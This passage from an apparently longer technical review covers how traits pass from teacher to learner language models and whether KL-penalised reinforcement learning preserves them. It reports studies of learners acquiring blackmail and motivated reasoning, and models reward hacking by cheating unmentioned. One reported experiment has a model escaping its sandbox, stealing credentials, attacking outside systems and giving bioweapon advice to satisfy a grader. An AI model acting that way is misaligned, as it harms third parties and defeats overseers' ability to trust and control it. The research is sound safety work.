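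A teacher's alignment can also pass to the learner. When an aligned teacher trained misaligned OLMo-3-7B learners on the varied prompts, all three methods brought them close to their original level of alignment without filtering. An aligned teacher could do this even on the kind of bad answers that had caused the misalignment. The recovery was more complete than the damage from a misaligned teacher, possibly because the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment.

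These results support choosing a teacher for its behaviour as well as its skill, but they apply to teachers and learners with the same starting weights. The varied prompts also asked for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, the tasks in which the teachers had learned to misbehave. Some of the transfer on those prompts may therefore come from slightly bad answers that the filter missed, rather than from signals no reader could notice.

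### Faults that pass between different models

In June 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of why filtering had worked surprisingly badly on the fine-tuning data for Gemini, the company's language model. The team looked at three unwanted traits:

- *Date confusion*: the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test used 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
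- *Blackmail*: in a highly contrived scenario, the model gets an opportunity to blackmail someone to protect its goals.
- *Negative emotion*: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Another model rated the intensity from 0 to 10.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, each time with answers from a different source. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

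The learner showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but mostly did not when trained on the original Olmo answers. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. The Kimi and GLM results fitted the same pattern, in which a teacher with more of a trait produced a learner with more of it.

Subliminal learning can't easily explain this, because it requires the teacher and learner to start from the same or closely matched models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights, and Kimi and GLM come from other companies. The learners also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they didn't simply take on each teacher's traits in proportion.

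Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts to Olmo's, and it then hardly depended on which teacher wrote the answers. The pretrained model also seems to matter, since Olmo's ended up with much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data. This suggests that the three traits didn't all come from the learner taking on a general "Gemini" character, because they would then probably have changed together.

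Olmo's clean record on blackmail may reflect a lack of ability rather than good behaviour, because it seldom recognised the opportunity for blackmail in the scenario. This weakens the comparison between Olmo and Gemini more than the comparison between sets of answers, since the learners all started from the same Gemini model.

### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

Google DeepMind's most useful finding is that one small set of prompts mattered for date confusion and another for blackmail. The first set was 734 prompts for which the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and the second was 540 for which one of the answers involved role-play. For each set, the team either chose which model's answers to use or deleted the prompts.

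| Prompts in the set | All other prompts | Does the learner show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |

Replacing about 7% of the answers was enough to remove date confusion, and replacing about 5% was enough to remove blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

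Filtering removes a teacher's bad examples, but it doesn't add good ones in the states where the learner needs them. Suppose a teacher passes too close to cyclists, and an engineer deletes every recording that shows a cyclist. The learner now has no example of how to pass one. Like a cloned driver outside its recordings, it must generalise from the rest of the teacher's driving, which may be just as impatient around parked cars. Recordings of a careful driver passing the same cyclists would show it what to do instead.

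The Google DeepMind team gives a similar interpretation. It suspects that Gemini often blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a learner that picks up this readiness also picks up blackmail. The team is less sure how the behaviour still reaches the learner after the answers that show it are deleted. Milder versions may remain in the other answers, or the learner may infer what kind of assistant would have written those answers.

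When the team replaced randomly chosen Olmo answers with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, but it took fewer Gemini answers to pass on blackmail. In one test, using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts raised the blackmail rate, although those answers made up less than 1% of the training data. The prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. A filter seems unlikely to single out refusals as a source of blackmail.

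An independent replication with open models got much the same result for blackmail. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in almost every run of the scenario. The learner, a Nemotron model from Nvidia, went from blackmailing in about 5% of runs to 26% after it trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. Deleting 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 9%. But a smaller Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers almost never blackmailed.

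In the replication, by contrast, negative emotion did depend on the teacher. A Qwen learner expressed more of it after training on answers from an especially emotional-sounding Gemma model than on answers from Llama, even when a filter removed every answer with the slightest sign of negative emotion. The learner's average was still under 1 on the 10-point scale, and discarding twice as many answers hardly lowered it further.

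### Excuses for breaking a rule

A teacher can also pass on a habit of *motivated reasoning*, in which a model looks for arguments for a choice it already favours. According to *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 30 November 2026), a learner can pick this up by copying a teacher's reasoning and answers. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for them.

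This teacher and the original Qwen3.5-9B each wrote three sets of training data. The first contained dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option. The second was 10% such dilemmas and 90% everyday tasks. In the third, the model was free to choose either the gamble or the guaranteed option. A separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on each of the six sets.

Learners could come to justify breaking the rule even after training on the dilemmas in which both options were allowed. A filter for broken rules would have removed nothing from that set. The learner could still copy a preference for gambling and a way of arguing for it, then apply both where gambling was forbidden.

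The habit also passed to Gemma 4 12B and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the transfer does not depend on shared starting weights. It is not subliminal either, because the gambles and the arguments for them are visible in the text. A filter that judged the quality of the reasoning might catch some of it, but it would have to recognise a biased argument even when the choice it supported was acceptable.

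The teacher's developers had trained it to have this fault, so the result does not show how common the fault is in ordinary teachers. It does mean that a model can acquire motivated reasoning just by copying a teacher that practised for a reward encouraging it, without practising for such a reward itself.

### Censorship that did and did not transfer

Some of the teacher's faults do not pass to the learner. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether a Chinese model passes on political censorship along with skill in financial reasoning. They trained the learner, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, on financial reasoning from the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

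The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question that is sensitive in China with a similar one about another country. One pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies rated each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap between the two ratings shows whether a model avoids China's difficult subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general.

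| Model | Censorship gap on 76 political pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no further training | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected reasoning | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | −1.4 |

When asked about the Great Leap Forward, the teacher blamed bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. The learner named collectivisation and inflated grain quotas.

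The three authors work at CTGT, which sells AI to the finance industry and has a commercial interest in showing that such models are safe to use. But the company released its questions, code and models, so others can check the result. The gap between teacher and learner is also far too large to be an accident of scoring.

The independent replication of Google DeepMind's work had the opposite result in a different setting. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The learner, Llama-3.2-3B, had only been pretrained and denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, with all China-related answers removed, it denied about 35%. The filter had found only four such answers, so open discussion of China can explain almost none of the effect.

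The two results can both be right. CTGT's learner was a finished model with settled ways of answering political questions, and it trained only on finance. The replication's learner was a small pretrained model that was only then learning to answer questions, and its teacher supplied every example. Askin and colleagues similarly found that mathematics carried much less misalignment than varied prompts. CTGT's learner may also have learned little from its teacher, since a copy trained on its own corrected reasoning did equally well in finance.

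CTGT's result is therefore reasonable evidence that narrow training does not change a finished model's political answers, but we can infer little from it about a new model that learns its general behaviour from a censored teacher.

Replacing answers also reduced censorship. The replication added 660 prompts about China to the general ones. The learner denied 48% of the facts when trained on Qwen's answers to these prompts, and about 5% when trained on an honest model's answers.

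### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Replacing the harmful part of a dataset requires knowing which fault to look for and which prompts encourage it. The link between role-play and blackmail, for example, was not obvious in advance. Egan and colleagues therefore propose a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing what it is.

One method fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares the changes in its weights. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills involved vary from task to task. For each direction in the weights, the method divides the average change by its variance, which favours consistent changes over large ones.

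Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 10 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average change, 6 compared with 1, but its variance is about 10.7, while the trait's is 0.005. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 200 for the trait. The researchers can then amplify the trait's direction until the model starts to mention the trait in unrelated answers, which shows them what the trait is. Subtracting that direction suppresses the trait.

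In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method recovered the animal preferences that the teachers had passed on, and removing them had almost no effect on performance. These traits came from instructions that applied to everything the teacher wrote, which suits the method. It always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also misses traits that are strong in some datasets and weak in others, so Google DeepMind's date confusion, which came mostly from prompts that mentioned dates, might be hard to find this way.

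## How much of the teacher's behaviour survives further reinforcement learning?

After learning from a teacher, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. The reward often measures something narrow, such as whether the final answer is correct, so this training could remove the safe habits the model learned from the teacher as well as the faults. Even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics can weaken a model's safety. The usual safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from the policy it had when reinforcement learning began, here called the cloned policy $\pi_0$.

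### What a KL penalty allows

With the penalty, the learner maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $y$ is a complete answer to prompt $x$ and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of divergence. Most of the fading imitation losses acted only in recorded states, but this penalty acts wherever the learner goes.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

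$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$. Call that distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the learner, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the cloned policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised.

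Suppose a cloned driver squeezes past a cyclist once in 1,000 times and otherwise waits. Squeezing past earns 10 points and waiting earns nothing. With $\beta=1$, the two actions have weights of $0.001\times e^{10}\approx 22$ and 0.999, so after further reinforcement learning the driver squeezes past 96% of the time. This falls to 13% with $\beta=2$ and 0.7% with $\beta=5$.

The penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity. A driver that always squeezed past would have a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. At $\beta=1$ the penalty would be 6.9 points, less than the 10 points it gains.

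If two actions earn the same reward, however, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the cloned policy. An action the cloned policy never takes also keeps a probability of zero. In theory, then, the penalty preserves behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, and how well it preserves other behaviour depends on how much reward the learner gains by changing it.

### The cloned policy is only a guess about the teacher

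Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a copy of the teacher doesn't guarantee staying close to the teacher. Suppose the expert never runs a red light, and the cloned policy does so 1% of the time. The forward KL from expert to clone is only log(1/0.99), about 0.01, so the clone looks accurate. A learner that also runs 1% of red lights has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the expert, because it does something the expert never does.

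Cohen and colleagues argue that better cloning would not solve this, because even a good predictor has to remain uncertain about what the expert would do in situations it has never seen. They study an ideal predictor that considers every computable rule that could have produced the recordings, and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. If no recorded drive includes snow, "drive like the expert" fits the data exactly as well as "drive like the expert until it snows, then do whatever earns the most reward". The second rule needs a longer program, and each extra bit halves its weight.

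If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor must still give it about a millionth of the total weight when snow first falls. A learner that makes the switch then accumulates a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most 20 log 2, or about 14 nats, however long it goes on behaving in a way the expert never would.

More recordings barely help, because they can't rule out the switch when its trigger has never occurred. They only leave fewer simple events that could still be the trigger, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

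The danger also depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward is harmful and that the learner is clever enough to get it. No computer could run the ideal predictor, so the proof doesn't show how large a budget is safe for a real model.

### A tutor that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. The learner wrote a tutor's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the reward. The learner's total KL divergence from Mixtral's own version of the tutor was limited to 10 or 20 over the whole 256-token conversation.

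The learner began sending empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns left room for more replies. With a budget of 20, it used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern of empty messages. Continuing the pattern then used almost none of the budget, because Mixtral also predicted more empty messages. With a budget of 10, the learner shifted towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original tutor better than the learner in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger.

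With a budget of 10, a learner can *always* do what Mixtral does in only one conversation in 22,000, since $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real tutor in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the learner's behaviour differed more from that of human writers than from Mixtral's imitation of it, but they did not measure this.

In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10, and more common with a budget of 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL per token is low, as happened with the repetition loops in distillation.

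The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the learner earned too little reward. The silence also did not depend on an unprecedented event, so the experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow simple, unhuman behaviour, but not the claim about new situations, which rests on the mathematics.

### Asking for help

The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious clone, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the expert and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three explanations remain:

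| Explanation | Waits | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 98% | 2% |
| C | 95% | 5% |
| Cautious clone | 95% | 0% |

The clone's probabilities add up to only 95%. In the other 5% of cases it asks a person what to do.

With suitable settings, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability. While it does, the clone never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. A KL budget measured from the clone is then at least as strict as one measured from the expert, and the learner cannot do anything the expert would never do.

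The drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer the learner's questions. A language model can wait for an answer more easily than a car on a motorway can. The theory guarantees that the questions become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but this still permits a lot of them. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the guarantee would hold and the learner would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

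A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the cautious clone for a large model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable learner achieves.

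### Does practice change a model less than copying does?

The theory describes how far reinforcement learning could move a learner from its teacher's behaviour. But in experiments so far, reinforcement learning has often changed models less than supervised fine-tuning has, even with no KL penalty.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can, using dozens of settings for each method. The fine-tuned models got worse at unrelated tasks as they improved at the new one, while the models trained by reinforcement learning improved with almost no loss on unrelated tasks.

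Their explanation is that practice reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 40% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Practice that only removes the wrong answers leaves the styles at 80% and 20%, with a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the original model. Copying an expert who always uses the second style also makes the model always right, but moves it further from the original, with a divergence of log 10, or 2.3.

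The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the digit experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned on the correct labels they calculated to be closest to the model's existing behaviour. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that staying close to that behaviour matters more than using a reward.

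Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the fine-tuning runs, the models copied correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the results for the two larger learners in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Learner and new task | Copying: gain | Copying: loss elsewhere | Practice: gain | Practice: loss elsewhere |
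|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These practice runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models trained on following instructions. Forgetting depended mainly on whether the current learner had written the training text. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers still caused severe forgetting if it wrote them all before training. Writing new answers before each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

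Chen and colleagues only partly agree with *RL's Razor* about the cause of forgetting. In their experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. A simulation they ran suggests that practice also causes forgetting when the new task is far enough from what the model already does.

### Old skills and safe conduct

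A model can keep its abilities through further reinforcement learning and still start to use them harmfully. *RL's Razor* tested abilities such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions, but not how the models responded to harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, but their main results average these with three other tests. A 10-point fall on one safety test would lower that average by only 2 points, and a gain on another test could cancel it.

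Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, looked at safety directly. Their theory starts from the optimum above. If $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the change in the share of safe answers is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(s,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} .$$

When safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. In the cyclist example with $\beta=1$, the formula gives −0.96, because the unsafe action earns all the reward.

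Further reinforcement learning that rewards correct mathematics or working code should do little harm to the behaviour learned from the teacher. Across five sets of harmful requests, models trained with such rewards gave harmful answers 3.2 percentage points less often than before, while two models that had learned to reason by copying worked answers gave them about 25 points more often.

The average hides some differences. These are the rates on the largest set, with 1,000 requests:

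| Starting model | Before | After practice | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (maths), 14.9% (code) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that initially complied with most harmful requests. The model that was safest at the start got worse on this set by more than chance would easily explain, though it showed no clear change on the four smaller sets. Practice still did much less damage than copying, but the copying models had trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

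### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

A 2026 comparison at Google DeepMind suggests that the later stages of training may change a large commercial model's safety very little. The interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's usual data, and compared the results with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training.

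The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. The team also ran automatic checks on responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two kinds of model had very similar results, which surprised the team, and it concluded that fine-tuning is a good place to intervene on Gemini's safety.

The team warns against applying this result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems its automatic checks flagged in user conversations were probably false alarms. The result also depends on the rewards Google used, since reinforcement learning with poorly designed tasks could have a different effect. If earlier finished models wrote some of the fine-tuning answers, the fine-tuned versions could already show effects of those models' reinforcement learning.

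### Learning to cheat after good demonstrations

Practice has changed behaviour much more when cheating earned reward. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks with three loopholes. Two were Olmo models that had learned to follow instructions only through supervised fine-tuning, and two were finished GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tried ($\beta$ of 0, 0.005 or 0.02).

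Such penalties offer little protection at the optimum. Passing the tests earned 4 points, so with $\beta=0.02$ the optimal policy multiplies the cloned probability of a successful cheat by $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, relative to a failed attempt. This is only a rough guide, because the training algorithm rescales rewards. The penalty may also have preserved honest-looking reasoning without preserving honest behaviour. With $\beta=0.02$, the larger Olmo model more often reasoned towards an honest solution and then cheated without mentioning it.

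Cheating did not reliably lead to wider misconduct. In the runs with the worst examples, the overall rate of misaligned answers was 4% to 6%, and the largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed. Models also have to find a cheat before practice can strengthen it. When the Olmo and GPT-OSS models had read about the loopholes in training documents but not in the prompt, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes Qwen3 models that learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt included an instruction to look for loopholes.

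The most serious case comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) put a model the size of Claude Opus through large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

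The same model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and misconduct would earn nothing. This is roughly what we would expect from the KL optimum, which keeps the old behaviour where it doesn't reduce reward and changes it where it does. Ordinary safety tests could therefore easily miss the change. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were vulnerable to cheating, to approximate a developer that had made little effort to prevent it, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training has this effect.

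*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cleaner training tasks could produce that improvement without making earlier habits more likely to survive further reinforcement learning.

Developers can also reward safe conduct during practice instead of relying on the teacher's safe conduct to survive it. In 2024, Anthropic found that training a model not to flatter users reduced how often it tampered with its own reward, but training it to be harmless had no significant effect.

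In September 2026, Anthropic reported on the training of Claude models that had attacked real systems during security tests. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. This biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more tasks designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it on a separate test.
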